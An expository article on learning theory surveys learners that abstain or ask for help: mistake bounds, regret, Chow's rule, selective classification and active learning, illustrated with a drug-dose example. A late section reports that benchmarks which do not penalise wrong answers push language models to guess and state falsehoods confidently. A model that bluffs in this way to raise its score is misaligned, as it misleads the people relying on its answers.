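# Learners that abstain or ask for help, and what they guarantee when no hypothesis is correct

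## Mistake bounds, regret and the option of saying "I don't know"

In online prediction, a learner receives inputs one at a time, predicts the label of each and then sees the correct label. The strongest classical results assume that one of the prediction rules the learner considers is always right. Under that assumption, the total number of errors stays below a fixed bound however long the sequence runs. Without it, the standard theorems guarantee only that the learner does about as well as the best rule it considers, which may be a poor one. Researchers have also studied learners that can output "I don't know" or ask someone who can answer. How much protection this gives when no rule is always right depends on the model, and often on details of how errors and abstentions are counted.

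Suppose a learner must predict from the dose of a drug whether a patient will improve. The input is the dose in milligrams, and the label is 1 if the patient improves and 0 if not. The labels need some restriction because, as Shalev-Shwartz (2012) points out in *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization*, an adversary who repeats one input and declares every prediction wrong can make any learner err on every round. The usual restriction starts from a hypothesis class, the set of prediction rules that the learner considers. Here the class contains 1,000 thresholds, one for each whole number *a* from 1 to 1,000. The threshold at *a* predicts improvement for every dose above *a* and no improvement for the rest. The problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class correctly labels every input that occurs, and agnostic if we don't assume this.

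### When one hypothesis is correct

The hypotheses that agree with every label so far form the version space. If a patient on 312.5 mg did not improve and a patient on 640.5 mg did, the version space contains the thresholds from 313 to 640. Its disagreement region, the inputs on which at least two of its hypotheses give different labels, runs from just above 313 mg to 640 mg. Outside this region, all hypotheses in the version space give the same label, and in the realizable case that label is right because the correct hypothesis is one of them.

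Even under realizability, a learner can make many mistakes. Suppose it always follows the lowest surviving threshold, while the true threshold is 1,000 and the doses arrive in the order 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and so on. Each prediction is wrong and eliminates only one hypothesis, so the learner errs 999 times before it reaches the true threshold.

The halving algorithm does far better by taking a majority vote over the version space. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) gives a short proof of its mistake bound. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the surviving hypotheses voted for the wrong label, and the correct label eliminates them. After M mistakes, at most N/2^M of the original N hypotheses remain. The correct hypothesis is never eliminated, so 1 ≤ N/2^M, which means M ≤ log₂ N. For N = 1,000, log₂ N is about 9.97, so the learner makes at most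 9 mistakes.

This argument does not depend on the length of the sequence, so the limit of 9 holds for a million patients or a billion. However, the limit does not restrict when the mistakes occur. Littlestone notes that an adversary can repeat one easy input for as long as it likes before presenting the hard ones.

Counting hypotheses is also a crude way to measure how hard a class is. In Littlestone's example, each hypothesis assigns label 1 to one point and 0 to all others, and the halving algorithm errs at most once however many points there are. The exact measure is the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner in the realizable case. Its formal definition uses complete binary trees with an input at each branching point and branches labelled 0 and 1. The dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree in which every path from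 root to leaf agrees with some hypothesis in the class. The adversary walks down this tree, always announcing the label the learner did not predict, and some hypothesis still fits all the announced labels.

For the 1,000 thresholds, such a tree is a binary search of depth 9, since a complete tree of depth 9 needs 512 different hypotheses and one of depth 10 would need 1,024. No deterministic learner can therefore improve on halving here. For other classes, Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm attains the limit. It groups the hypotheses in the version space by the label they predict, then chooses the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. Each mistake lowers the version space's dimension by at least one. Otherwise both groups would contain a tree as deep as the original, and joining the two under a new root would produce a tree deeper than the version space's dimension,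 which is impossible.

If the threshold can be any real number between 0 and 1, the adversary can ask about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and keep halving the gap forever. The Littlestone dimension is therefore infinite, and no finite mistake bound exists even though some hypothesis is correct. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Here it is 1, because a single input can receive either label, but no threshold gives 1 to a lower input and 0 to a higher one. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, point to this class when they contrast two settings: finite VC dimension suffices for learning when inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, while a worst-case mistake bound against an adversary requires finite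 Littlestone dimension.

### When none is

Suppose now that the drug helps between 400 and 900 mg and does harm above 900 mg, and that one patient in a hundred receives more than 900 mg. No threshold describes this correctly for every patient. The best hypothesis in the class, the one with the fewest errors, is the threshold at 400 mg, which misclassifies the 1% of patients who receive more than 900 mg.

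The halving algorithm fails immediately. A patient who improved on 500 mg rules out every threshold from 500 mg upwards, and a patient who got worse on 950 mg rules out every threshold below 950 mg, so the version space is empty. The proof used realizability only to guarantee that at least one hypothesis remains, and nothing can replace that step.

The usual substitute for a mistake bound is a bound on regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best hypothesis in the class. But regret can still grow linearly with the number of rounds, T, if the adversary sees each prediction before choosing the label. If the class contains only the rules "always 0" and "always 1", the adversary can make the learner err on all T rounds, while the better rule errs on at most T/2. Shalev-Shwartz credits this observation to the information theorist Thomas Cover. The learner can avoid this linear regret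 by randomizing its predictions, provided the environment must fix each label before the random draw. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) note in *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* that an agnostic learner needs randomization for every class with at least two hypotheses.

The standard algorithm reduces a hypothesis's weight after each error instead of eliminating it. The version in *Agnostic Online Learning*, by Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz, gives every hypothesis a starting weight of 1 and multiplies that weight by e^(−η) each time the hypothesis is wrong, where η is a small learning rate. The learner predicts 1 with probability equal to the share of the total weight held by hypotheses that predict 1.

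The regret bound follows from watching the total weight W. If the best hypothesis errs L* times, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL*), so W ends at least that high. In a round where the learner errs with probability p, a share p of the weight sits on wrong hypotheses, and W shrinks by a factor of at most e^(−ηp + η²/8), by a standard inequality due to Hoeffding. Over T rounds, with L the expected number of errors, W ends no higher than N·e^(−ηL + η²T/8). Putting the two estimates together gives

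L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Setting η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the two terms equal, and the regret is then at most √(½ · ln N · T).

With 1,000 hypotheses and a million patients, η is about 0.0074 and the regret bound is about 1,860. The best threshold errs on 10,000 patients, so the bound on the learner's errors is about 11,860, compared with 9 in the realizable case.

Ben-David and colleagues reduce the smaller figure to roughly 10,380 with a bound of M* + √(2M* ln N) + ln N, which applies when the learner knows in advance that the best hypothesis errs at most M* times. No refinement can remove the best hypothesis's own mistakes from such a bound. Filmus and colleagues show that for a class of Littlestone dimension d whose best hypothesis errs k times, the optimal expected number of mistakes is k plus a term of order √(kd) + d. For deterministic learners, the leading term in the worst case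 is 2k.

Over a longer sequence of ten million patients, the regret bound rises to about 5,880. This is a smaller excess per patient than before, but the best threshold now errs 100,000 times. A learner can also have low regret without ever learning about overdoses. If it always copies the threshold at 400, its regret is zero, but it is wrong about every patient above 900 mg, no matter how many it sees. More generally, Ben-David and colleagues state that no finite bound on the number of mistakes exists in the unrealizable case.

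### Noise, exceptions and arbitrary labels

"No hypothesis is correct" covers many situations, some much harder than others. A method that works in one can fail completely in another, so the assumption behind each guarantee needs careful checking.

Label noise is the mildest case. Suppose that the threshold at 400 is the right rule, with no harm at high doses, but that a clerk records each outcome wrongly with probability 1%, independently. The best hypothesis then disagrees with about 10,000 records in a million. Yet if the noise rate is at most γ < ½, Ben-David and colleagues show that the learner's expected number of errors, measured against the true outcomes, is at most ln N / (1 − 2√(γ(1−γ))). With γ = 0.01 and N = 1,000 hypotheses, this is about 8.6 over any number of rounds. At a noise rate of 25%, the bound is about 52. Measured against the clerk's records at the 1% noise rate, the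 learner still errs about 10,000 times in a million, because the clerk's errors are random and can't be predicted.

The algorithm behind this result is the same weighted vote with a much larger learning rate, ½ ln((1−γ)/γ). At 1% noise, each error reduces a hypothesis's weight by nine tenths, compared with less than one hundredth in the agnostic setting. Removing a hypothesis after a single contradiction would still be a mistake, because the correct threshold would have only about a 37% chance of lasting 100 rounds.

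Heinzler (2025), in *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings*, orders the common models of label noise by the strength of their assumptions. The most restrictive model has one constant flip rate for all inputs. A weaker one lets the rate vary with the input but keeps it bounded away from one half. A still weaker one lets the rate come arbitrarily close to one half, provided that inputs where this happens are rare. The fully agnostic case assumes even less.

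In a different kind of failure, some hypothesis is right except on a bounded number of occasions, and this assumption involves no probabilities. If the best of 1,000 hypotheses errs at most 5 times in all, the sharper bound above gives about 20 expected errors in total, however long the sequence is. The expected number of mistakes therefore stays finite, provided that the exceptions run out. The literature counts exceptions in two ways. Filmus and colleagues count the rounds on which the best hypothesis errs. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, count the inputs on which the true rule differs from a hypothesis, so an input that recurs counts only once.

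When labels are arbitrary, the remaining case, only the regret bound holds. The overdose example belongs here, although nothing in it is random or malicious, because it is a case of misspecification, in which a fixed rule outside the class produces the labels. If the true rule had differed from the threshold at 400 on only a handful of doses, it would have counted as a bounded number of exceptions. But it differs on a whole range of doses that keeps turning up, so the error count of the best hypothesis grows in proportion to time. The totals alone don't show whether 10,000 contradictions in a million come from a careless clerk or from a missing hypothesis. The clerk's errors are scattered over all doses and are best ignored, but the contradictions caused by the missing hypothesis all fall above 900 mg, and it is a mistake to ignore them.

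### What abstaining changes

*The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) opens with the example of a general practitioner who can either guess at a puzzling patient's diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist. A referral takes time and money, but a wrong diagnosis may be much worse. Formally, the learner can output "I don't know" as well as the labels 0 and 1.

In the realizable case, a learner that predicts where the version space is unanimous and abstains in the disagreement region never errs. How often it abstains depends on where the inputs come from. Suppose the thresholds are real numbers and the inputs are drawn independently from one distribution. Each of the first n inputs is equally likely to have arrived last, and only the nearest one on each side of the true threshold can fall in the disagreement region left by the others. The chance of abstaining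 on the nth input is therefore at most 2/n, so the expected number of abstentions in a million rounds is at most about 29. Heinzler uses the same symmetry argument for rectangles. If an adversary always chooses the midpoint of the disagreement region, the learner abstains on every round.

Predicting whenever the surviving hypotheses agree is justified only if one of them is correct. Once a patient has improved on 500 mg, every surviving threshold predicts that 950 mg will help. A dose of 950 mg lies well outside the disagreement region, so the learner predicts improvement instead of abstaining, and the patient gets worse.

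A learner that abstains on every input is never wrong, and Heinzler observes that this trivial strategy is the best way to minimize errors unless abstentions carry a penalty. A guarantee therefore has to limit both errors and abstentions. Zhang and Chaudhuri allow at most k mistakes and at most m rounds on which the learner either errs or abstains. Setting k = 0 gives zero-error prediction, where m limits only the abstentions.

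The number of mistakes and the number of abstentions constrain each other. Balsubramani points out that a learner that never errs and abstains at most B times becomes an ordinary learner with at most B mistakes if it guesses wherever it would have abstained. So a learner that never errs on the 1,000 thresholds must abstain at least 9 times in the worst case, since otherwise guessing would give it a mistake bound below the Littlestone dimension, which is impossible. In harder settings, avoiding mistakes takes more abstentions. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) shows that when an adversary may insert its own inputs into a stream of T rounds, then for any α between 0 and 1, some adversary forces either errors of order T^α or abstentions of order T^(1−α). Ignoring constant factors, a learner that guarantees far fewer than 100 errors in a million rounds must accept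 on the order of 10,000 abstentions.

Models count abstentions differently, so two theorems that both allow "few abstentions" may be bounding different quantities. Some models assign each abstention a fixed penalty and add it to the penalty for errors. Zhang and Chaudhuri count every abstention, with fraud detection and medical diagnosis in mind, where a person has to review each case the learner abstains on. Blanchard and colleagues count errors on all inputs, but count abstentions only on clean inputs, which come from the ordinary distribution, and not on those an adversary inserted. Since the learner isn't told which inputs were clean, it can count its errors but can't tell how many of its abstentions count.

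It also matters whether the learner sees the label after it abstains. In Zhang and Chaudhuri's model, it sees the label on every round. Blanchard and colleagues treat that case and also censored feedback, in which an abstention hides the label, as when a clinic turns a patient away and never hears how things went. A learner that always abstains under censored feedback learns nothing about the labels. In the original zero-error model, as Balsubramani describes it, the learner sees the label only after it says "I don't know", as a doctor might get a specialist's answer only after a referral. If the class contains a correct hypothesis, the learner doesn't need the other labels, because every prediction it makes is right. But in the overdose example, the learner predicts improvement at 950 mg, never receives the label that would correct it, and makes the same prediction for the next patient on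 that dose.

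## Paying a fixed price for each abstention

A common way to weigh abstentions against errors is to assign a penalty of 1 to each error and a fixed penalty c, between 0 and 1, to each abstention. The goal is to keep the total penalty low. If a wrong decision about a patient costs a clinic $10,000 and a referral to a specialist costs $1,000, then c = 0.1, and ten referrals count as much as one wrong decision.

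### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, a pattern recognition researcher, analysed these losses in a 1970 paper. Suppose the learner knows the probability of each label for a given input, and let q be the probability of the more likely label. Predicting that label is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the average loss is 1 − q. Abstaining always incurs a loss of c, so it is better when c < 1 − q, or equivalently when q < 1 − c. The learner can make this comparison separately for every input, so no other rule has a lower average loss.

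With c = 0.1, the learner predicts only when it is at least 90% sure. If a patient has a 93% chance of improving, predicting improvement has an expected loss of 0.07, compared with 0.1 for a referral, so the learner predicts. If the chance is 80%, the expected loss from predicting rises to 0.2, so the learner refers the patient. With two labels, the probability q of the more likely label is always at least 1/2, so abstaining can't reduce the expected loss when c is 1/2 or more. As c approaches zero, the learner must be nearly certain before it predicts. Knows-what-it-knows learning, which allows no wrong predictions, corresponds to an infinite loss for each error.

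The rule relies on the learner's probability estimates, but a wrong estimate does no harm if it falls on the same side of 1 − c as the truth and favours the same label. Otherwise, the harm depends on whether the estimate is too high or too low. With c = 0.1, a learner that estimates a 95% chance of being right when the true chance is 70% will predict, for an average loss of 0.3 instead of the 0.1 for abstaining. If it estimates 85% when the true chance is 99%, it will abstain, for a loss of 0.1 instead of an average of 0.01. An unnecessary abstention never adds more than c to the loss, but an overconfident prediction can lose the full 1 every time, so overconfidence is the bigger danger when c is small.

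An estimate can also be accurate on average but useless for deciding when to abstain. In the overdose example, suppose half of all patients receive more than 400 mg, including the 1% of all patients who receive more than 900 mg and are harmed by the drug. A learner that considers only thresholds might estimate a single improvement rate of 98% for everyone above 400 mg. On average this is correct, since 98% of these patients do improve, but a patient on 950 mg has no chance of improving. If the learner applies Chow's rule with c = 0.1, it predicts improvement for everyone above 400 mg, so it never abstains on the patients above 900 mg and is wrong about all of them.

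### Online prediction with arbitrary labels

When an adversary chooses the labels, the learner has no probabilities to estimate. *Fast Rates for Online Prediction with Abstention* (Neu and Zhivotovskiy, 2020) keeps the fixed prices and assumes nothing about the labels. In each round, the learner sees what N hypotheses predict, then outputs 0, 1 or an abstention. It sees the correct label afterwards even if it abstained. The learner is compared with the best single hypothesis, which can't abstain.

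Without abstentions, regret in this setting grows with the square root of the number of rounds T. Neu and Zhivotovskiy show that with abstentions, for any c below 1/2, regret is at most of order ln N / (1 − 2c), regardless of T. For N = 1,000 and c = 0.4, this is 6.9/0.2, or about 35, and a sharper version of their theorem halves it to about 17. Without abstentions, the bound for the same N is about 1,860 after a million rounds and keeps growing.

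Neu and Zhivotovskiy's algorithm starts from the usual weighted vote, which multiplies a hypothesis's weight by e^(−η) after each error. Suppose hypotheses with 80% of the weight predict improvement and the rest predict none. The ordinary learner follows the majority with probability 80% and the minority with probability 20%. Their learner never follows the minority, and instead predicts improvement with probability 60% and abstains with probability 40%. In effect, it replaces the 20% of minority predictions, and an equal share of majority predictions, with abstentions. Half of those predictions would have been wrong whichever label is correct, so their average loss would have been 1/2, while the loss for abstaining is only c.

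To see why this small saving removes the dependence on T, let r be the share of the weight on hypotheses that are wrong in a given round. The ordinary learner's expected cost is r, and the abstaining learner's is

r − (1 − 2c) · min(r, 1 − r).

The round multiplies the total weight by 1 − r(1 − e^(−η)). We write this factor as e^(−ηm) and call m the round's "mix loss". As in the ordinary regret proof, the total weight starts at N and ends no lower than e^(−ηL*), where L* is the best hypothesis's number of errors. The mix losses of all rounds therefore sum to at most L* + (ln N)/η, which does not contain T explicitly.

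The ordinary learner's cost r can exceed the mix loss m by as much as η/8 in each round, which adds up to the ηT/8 term in the usual regret bound. The abstaining learner's expected cost never exceeds m if η ≤ 2(1 − 2c). To prove this, Neu and Zhivotovskiy treat the expected cost and m as functions of r, which agree at r = 0 and r = 1. In between, the expected cost follows two straight lines that meet at r = 1/2, while m is a curve that bends upwards, so it's enough to compare their slopes at the two ends.

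With c = 0.4 and η = 0.4, the numbers for the 80–20 vote are close. If the majority is right, the abstaining learner pays 0.16 on average and the mix loss is 0.171, while the ordinary learner pays 0.2. If the majority is wrong, the three figures are 0.76, 0.765 and 0.8. Summing over all rounds, the abstaining learner's expected total cost is at most

L* + ln N / (2(1 − 2c)).

The advantage vanishes as c approaches 1/2. For 1,000 hypotheses, the regret bound is about 173 at c = 0.49 and about 1,730 at c = 0.499, which is hardly better than the ordinary bound for a million rounds. Neu and Zhivotovskiy also prove that for c between 1/4 and 1/2, no algorithm can improve on their result by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Randomization is still necessary, because an adversary can force regret of at least cT/2 on any deterministic learner, even one that abstains.

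For an infinite class of Littlestone dimension d, the bound becomes d · ln(eT/d) / (2(1 − 2c)), which grows only logarithmically with T. The class of thresholds at arbitrary real numbers has infinite Littlestone dimension, so this result gives no guarantee for it.

All of these bounds include the comparator's errors. In the overdose example, the best threshold errs on 10,000 patients in a million, so at c = 0.4 the abstaining learner is guaranteed a total cost of at most about 10,017. Over ten million patients, the bound is about 100,017. The guarantee also doesn't limit errors separately from abstentions. A cost of 10,017 could come entirely from errors, or from about 25,000 abstentions and no errors.

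In this example it would consist almost entirely of errors. The learner abstains when the weighted hypotheses disagree, but after the early rounds nearly all the weight is on thresholds close to 400 mg, which all predict that 950 mg will help. The learner therefore almost never abstains on an overdose, although referring all 10,000 of these patients would have incurred a total penalty of only 4,000.

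### Letting the hypotheses abstain

One remedy is to compare the learner with rules that can also abstain. In *Online Learning with Abstentions*, Cortes, DeSalvo and colleagues (2017) let each hypothesis be a pair of functions, one that predicts the label and one that decides whether to abstain. For the drug, a pair might predict with the 400 mg threshold and abstain above 900 mg. At c = 0.4, this pair never errs and has a total loss of 4,000 per million patients.

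Their algorithm for arbitrary labels, EXP3-ABS, has regret of at most √(2(c² + 1) T ln K) for K pairs. Combining 1,000 thresholds with 1,000 abstention cutoffs gives a million pairs, and the regret bound for a million patients is then about 5,660. The guaranteed total is about 9,660, slightly below the 10,017 guaranteed when only the learner can abstain. Over ten million patients the difference is much larger, with totals of about 57,900 and 100,017. The gain depends on including a cutoff near 900 mg. If every pair predicts improvement at 950 mg, the errors stay in the comparator's total.

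The √T in this bound is for a harder problem with censored feedback, meaning that the learner doesn't see the label when it abstains. After a prediction it can compute every pair's loss, but after an abstention it knows only that each pair that would also have abstained has loss c.

EXP3-ABS picks a pair at random in each round. To correct for the missing labels, it divides each cost it observes by the probability of having observed it, which makes its cost estimates right on average. For example, if the learner had a one-in-ten chance of predicting for a patient and the label appears, the cost of each pair that predicts is multiplied by ten. Neu and Zhivotovskiy consider it unclear whether refining these techniques could remove the growth with T.

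The missing labels cause trouble even when examples are drawn independently from a fixed distribution. Cortes and colleagues find that the average of a pair's observed losses can be a biased guide to which pair to favour, because the input affects both the pair's loss and whether the learner sees it. Their second algorithm, UCB-GT, avoids the bias by estimating from past data which pairs reveal information about which others. In their experiments on artificial and real data, it clearly outperformed a simpler unbiased method.

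### Fewer labels in active learning

Letting a learner abstain for a fixed penalty can also reduce how many labels it needs. In active learning, the learner has a large pool of unlabelled inputs from one distribution and chooses which labels to request. It aims for an average loss within ε of that of the best hypothesis in the class. For thresholds in the realizable case, binary search needs on the order of log(1/ε) labels, compared with 1/ε when the inputs to label are chosen at random.

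This advantage can disappear in the agnostic case. *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) starts from a 2006 result by Matti Kääriäinen, who showed that an active learner in this case may need on the order of 1/ε² labels, as many as a learner that can't choose which examples get labeled. Noise alone can cause this, and so can misspecification, even with noiseless labels and a class of only two hypotheses.

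Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy illustrate the noisy case with a single input and two hypotheses, one for each label. Suppose one label has probability 51%, and the learner doesn't know which. The better hypothesis errs 49% of the time and the worse one 51%. To get within ε = 0.01 of the better hypothesis, a learner that must predict has to find out which hypothesis is better, which takes on the order of 10,000 labels. If each abstention counts as 0.49 of an error, the learner can do as well as the better hypothesis by abstaining, without requesting any labels.

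Their theorem extends this saving to every distribution, including misspecified ones. Write the price of an abstention as ½ − p. The number of labels is then at most of order

(dθ/p²) · ln²(d/(pεδ)),

where d is the VC dimension, δ is the allowed probability of failure and θ is the disagreement coefficient, which measures how much hypotheses close to the best one disagree among themselves. For thresholds, θ stays bounded, so the number of labels grows only with the square of log(1/ε).

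The factor 1/p² matters in practice. For thresholds with ε = 0.001 and δ = 5%, ignoring constant factors, the formula gives about 15,000 labels at a price of 0.4, compared with 1/ε² = 1,000,000. At a price of 0.49, it gives about 2.1 million, so the formula shows no saving at this accuracy. With ε = 0.00001 and a price of 0.49, it gives about 3.7 million labels, compared with 1/ε² = 10 billion.

Abstaining whenever labels are noisy can give a learner a higher loss than predicting. If the right rule is in the class and a quarter of labels are wrong at random, predicting with that rule gives an average loss of 0.25, while each abstention gives a loss of 0.49. Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy show that their algorithm rarely abstains in such cases.

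If the best possible rule may lie outside the class, achieving similar savings without abstention requires three conditions. The probability that noise flips a label must stay below one half by a fixed margin, any two hypotheses in the class must differ on at most some fixed number of inputs, and the class's star number, a measure of its complexity, must be finite. Thresholds on the real line fail the second condition because two different thresholds disagree on infinitely many inputs.

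The comparator is still the best hypothesis in the class, so using fewer labels doesn't necessarily reduce errors. In the overdose example, a classifier that errs on every patient above 900 mg meets the guarantee with an average loss of 1%.

### Penalties for guessing in language-model tests

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring. A model with no information about someone's birthday can name a random date and have a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading. They argue that developers who optimize for such tests encourage models to make confident false statements.

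They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With probability q of being right, the expected score for answering is

q − (1 − q) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive exactly when q > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50% and 9 points for 90%. For 75% the formula gives 3, although the paper prints 2.

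This is Chow's rule with c = 1 − t. Compared with a correct answer, "I don't know" loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses 1 + t/(1 − t) = 1/(1 − t) points, so abstaining loses 1 − t times as much as answering wrongly. Under ordinary grading both lose 1 point, so c = 1 and the threshold for answering is zero.

Some school and university entrance exams already penalize wrong answers, as earlier hallucination tests did. Kalai and colleagues want mainstream benchmarks to state the threshold in their instructions. If a test hides its penalty, which model scores best depends on the size of that penalty, with heavier penalties favoring models that abstain more. If the test states the threshold, one model can be best at every setting by changing when it answers. Testers can check for this by varying the threshold and comparing the rates of right and wrong answers. As with Chow's rule, the incentive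 works properly only if the model's confidence is accurate, because a model that assigns 99% confidence to a false answer will still give it under the 9-point penalty.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software engineering, already penalizes wrong answers. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so answering raises a model's expected score when the model is more than 50% confident. The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and questions the model declined. A model that gets 99% of questions right and guesses wrongly on the rest has a hallucination rate of 100%, even though it answers only 1% of all questions wrongly.

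In mid-November 2026, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported the rate as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Three weeks earlier, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

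The best model depends heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly and Argon 48%, and their hallucination rates imply that they answered about 5% and 2% incorrectly. Opus 5.5's net score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply that it answered about 65% correctly and 17% incorrectly. Of these three, Opus leads if errors carry no penalty, and Carbon leads under the test's 1-point penalty. With a 9-point penalty and the same answers, Argon would lead with about 29, followed by Carbon with 16 and Opus with −91. However, models told about the heavier penalty might answer fewer questions.

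A model can guess less without giving fewer correct answers. On an earlier version of the question set, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose slightly.

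## Predicting only where all plausible hypotheses agree

When each abstention carries a fixed penalty, a learner can meet its guarantee and still make many errors. Another approach is to fix the quality of the predictions first and then work out how often the learner must abstain. In the standard form of this approach, called selective classification, the learner receives m independent labelled examples from one distribution, then predicts or abstains on new inputs from the same distribution. Its coverage is the share of inputs on which it predicts.

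### Reliable and useful learning

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, call a learning algorithm reliable if the program it produces gives either the correct label or "I don't know". They also require the algorithm to be useful, which rules out producing a program that always abstains. An algorithm is useful if, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, its program abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs. The usual standard in learning theory allows the program to be wrong on that fraction.

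Their learner achieves this by keeping every formula that fits the data. In their example, it has to learn who counts as a taxpayer's dependent. A teacher breaks this rule into simpler ones, such as "is my child or my parent", which the learner learns one at a time. To learn each later rule, it uses only examples on which all the formulas it kept for each earlier rule agree, because the earlier rules' values are certain there. If the finished program abstains, the learner can identify which simple rule is in doubt and request more examples of it.

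### The consistent selective strategy

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies the same idea for general hypothesis classes. Its consistent selective strategy predicts where all hypotheses in the version space agree and abstains elsewhere. As before, the strategy never errs in the realizable case, because the version space always contains the correct hypothesis.

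No other strategy that guarantees zero errors can predict more often. Suppose a learner predicts 1 on an input where two surviving hypotheses disagree. The hypothesis that gives label 0 fits the whole sample, so it could be correct, and then the prediction would be wrong.

The learner can decide whether to abstain without listing the version space. For each new input, it can check whether any hypothesis fits the sample with that input labeled 1, then whether any fits with it labeled 0, and abstain if the answer is yes both times. For linear classifiers, each check is a standard test of whether a line or plane can separate two sets of points.

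For thresholds on a continuous scale, the strategy abstains only between the nearest examples on either side of the true threshold. This gap can hold more than a share ε of inputs only if, on at least one side, the sample missed the ε/2 of inputs closest to the threshold. The probability of this is at most 2(1 − ε/2)^m, which is below 2e^(−εm/2). With probability at least 1 − δ, the coverage is therefore at least

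1 − (2/m) ln(2/δ).

With 10,000 patients and δ = 5%, the learner abstains on at most 0.074% of new patients.

For any class of N hypotheses, El-Yaniv and Wiener guarantee coverage of at least 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. At most 2^N sets of hypotheses could form the version space. If the members of a set disagree on more than a fraction ε of inputs, they can all remain in the version space only if all m examples fall where they agree, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. Summing over all 2^N sets gives the bound.

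For 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the guaranteed coverage is about 93%, much less than the direct calculation gives for thresholds. But the factor N is unavoidable in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this with a class of hypotheses that each assign label 1 to a single point. The halving algorithm makes at most one mistake on this class. However, each example labelled 0 eliminates only one hypothesis, so until the learner finds the point with label 1, it has to abstain on nearly all the points it hasn't seen.

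For infinite classes, coverage can be zero however large the sample is. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the inputs lie on two arcs in the plane that bulge towards each other, and a line between the arcs separates the two labels. For any new input, some other line separates it from the sampled points on its arc and still classifies every example correctly. The learner therefore abstains on every input outside the sample. The class has a VC dimension of only 3, so a learner that always predicts would soon make few errors.

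Most distributions are easier. El-Yaniv and Wiener show that if the inputs come from a mixture of a fixed number of Gaussians, the abstention rate of linear classifiers falls as 1/m, apart from logarithmic factors that grow quickly with the number of dimensions.

All these coverage figures require new inputs to come from the same distribution as the sample. Zhang and Chaudhuri note that if an adversary chooses the inputs instead, the learner may have to abstain N − 1 times, which is 999 times for 1,000 thresholds.

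### One wrong label

Suppose the threshold at 400 mg is correct and the sample contains four patients. Those on 300.5 and 350.5 mg did not improve, and those on 450.5 and 500.5 mg did. The version space then contains the thresholds from 351 to 450 mg.

If a clerk wrongly records that the patient on 300.5 mg improved, no threshold fits all four records, and the empty version space shows that something is wrong. But if the clerk makes this mistake about the patient on 350.5 mg instead, the thresholds from 301 to 350 fit all four records, and all of them predict that 380 mg will help. The learner then wrongly predicts improvement, and nothing in the sample reveals the problem.

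A larger sample doesn't help, because it makes the correct threshold even less likely to fit every record. Heinzler points out that a learner facing noise can't rely on individual labels, so it needs another way to decide when the evidence against a hypothesis is strong enough to reject it.

### Keeping every hypothesis that is nearly the best

With noisy labels, every hypothesis may make errors in every part of the input space. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener) therefore replaces zero error with the weaker goal of doing as well as the best hypothesis in the class wherever the learner predicts. *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification* (Wiener and El-Yaniv, 2015) develops the first paper's algorithm further under the name "low-error selective strategy".

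The algorithm first finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample. It then keeps every hypothesis whose error rate on the sample exceeds this minimum by at most 2σ, where

σ = 2√(2(d ln(2em/d) + ln(8/δ))/m)

and d is the VC dimension. On a new input, it predicts if all the hypotheses it kept agree, and abstains otherwise. When a correct hypothesis exists, the version space plays the role of this larger set.

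The margin of 2σ ensures that the best hypothesis is very likely to be in the set. Call the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the sample f̂, and the one with the lowest true error rate f*. With high probability, sampling error adds at most σ to the error rate of f* on the sample and hides at most σ of the true error rate of f̂. Since f* has the lowest true error rate,

sample error of f* ≤ true error of f* + σ ≤ true error of f̂ + σ ≤ sample error of f̂ + 2σ.

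So the learner keeps f*, and wherever the hypotheses it keeps all agree, they agree with f*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample, every label the learner predicts is the label f* gives that input. Wiener and El-Yaniv call such a learner pointwise-competitive. The guarantee covers each prediction separately, which is much stronger than matching the best hypothesis's average error, but it doesn't ensure that f* is right.

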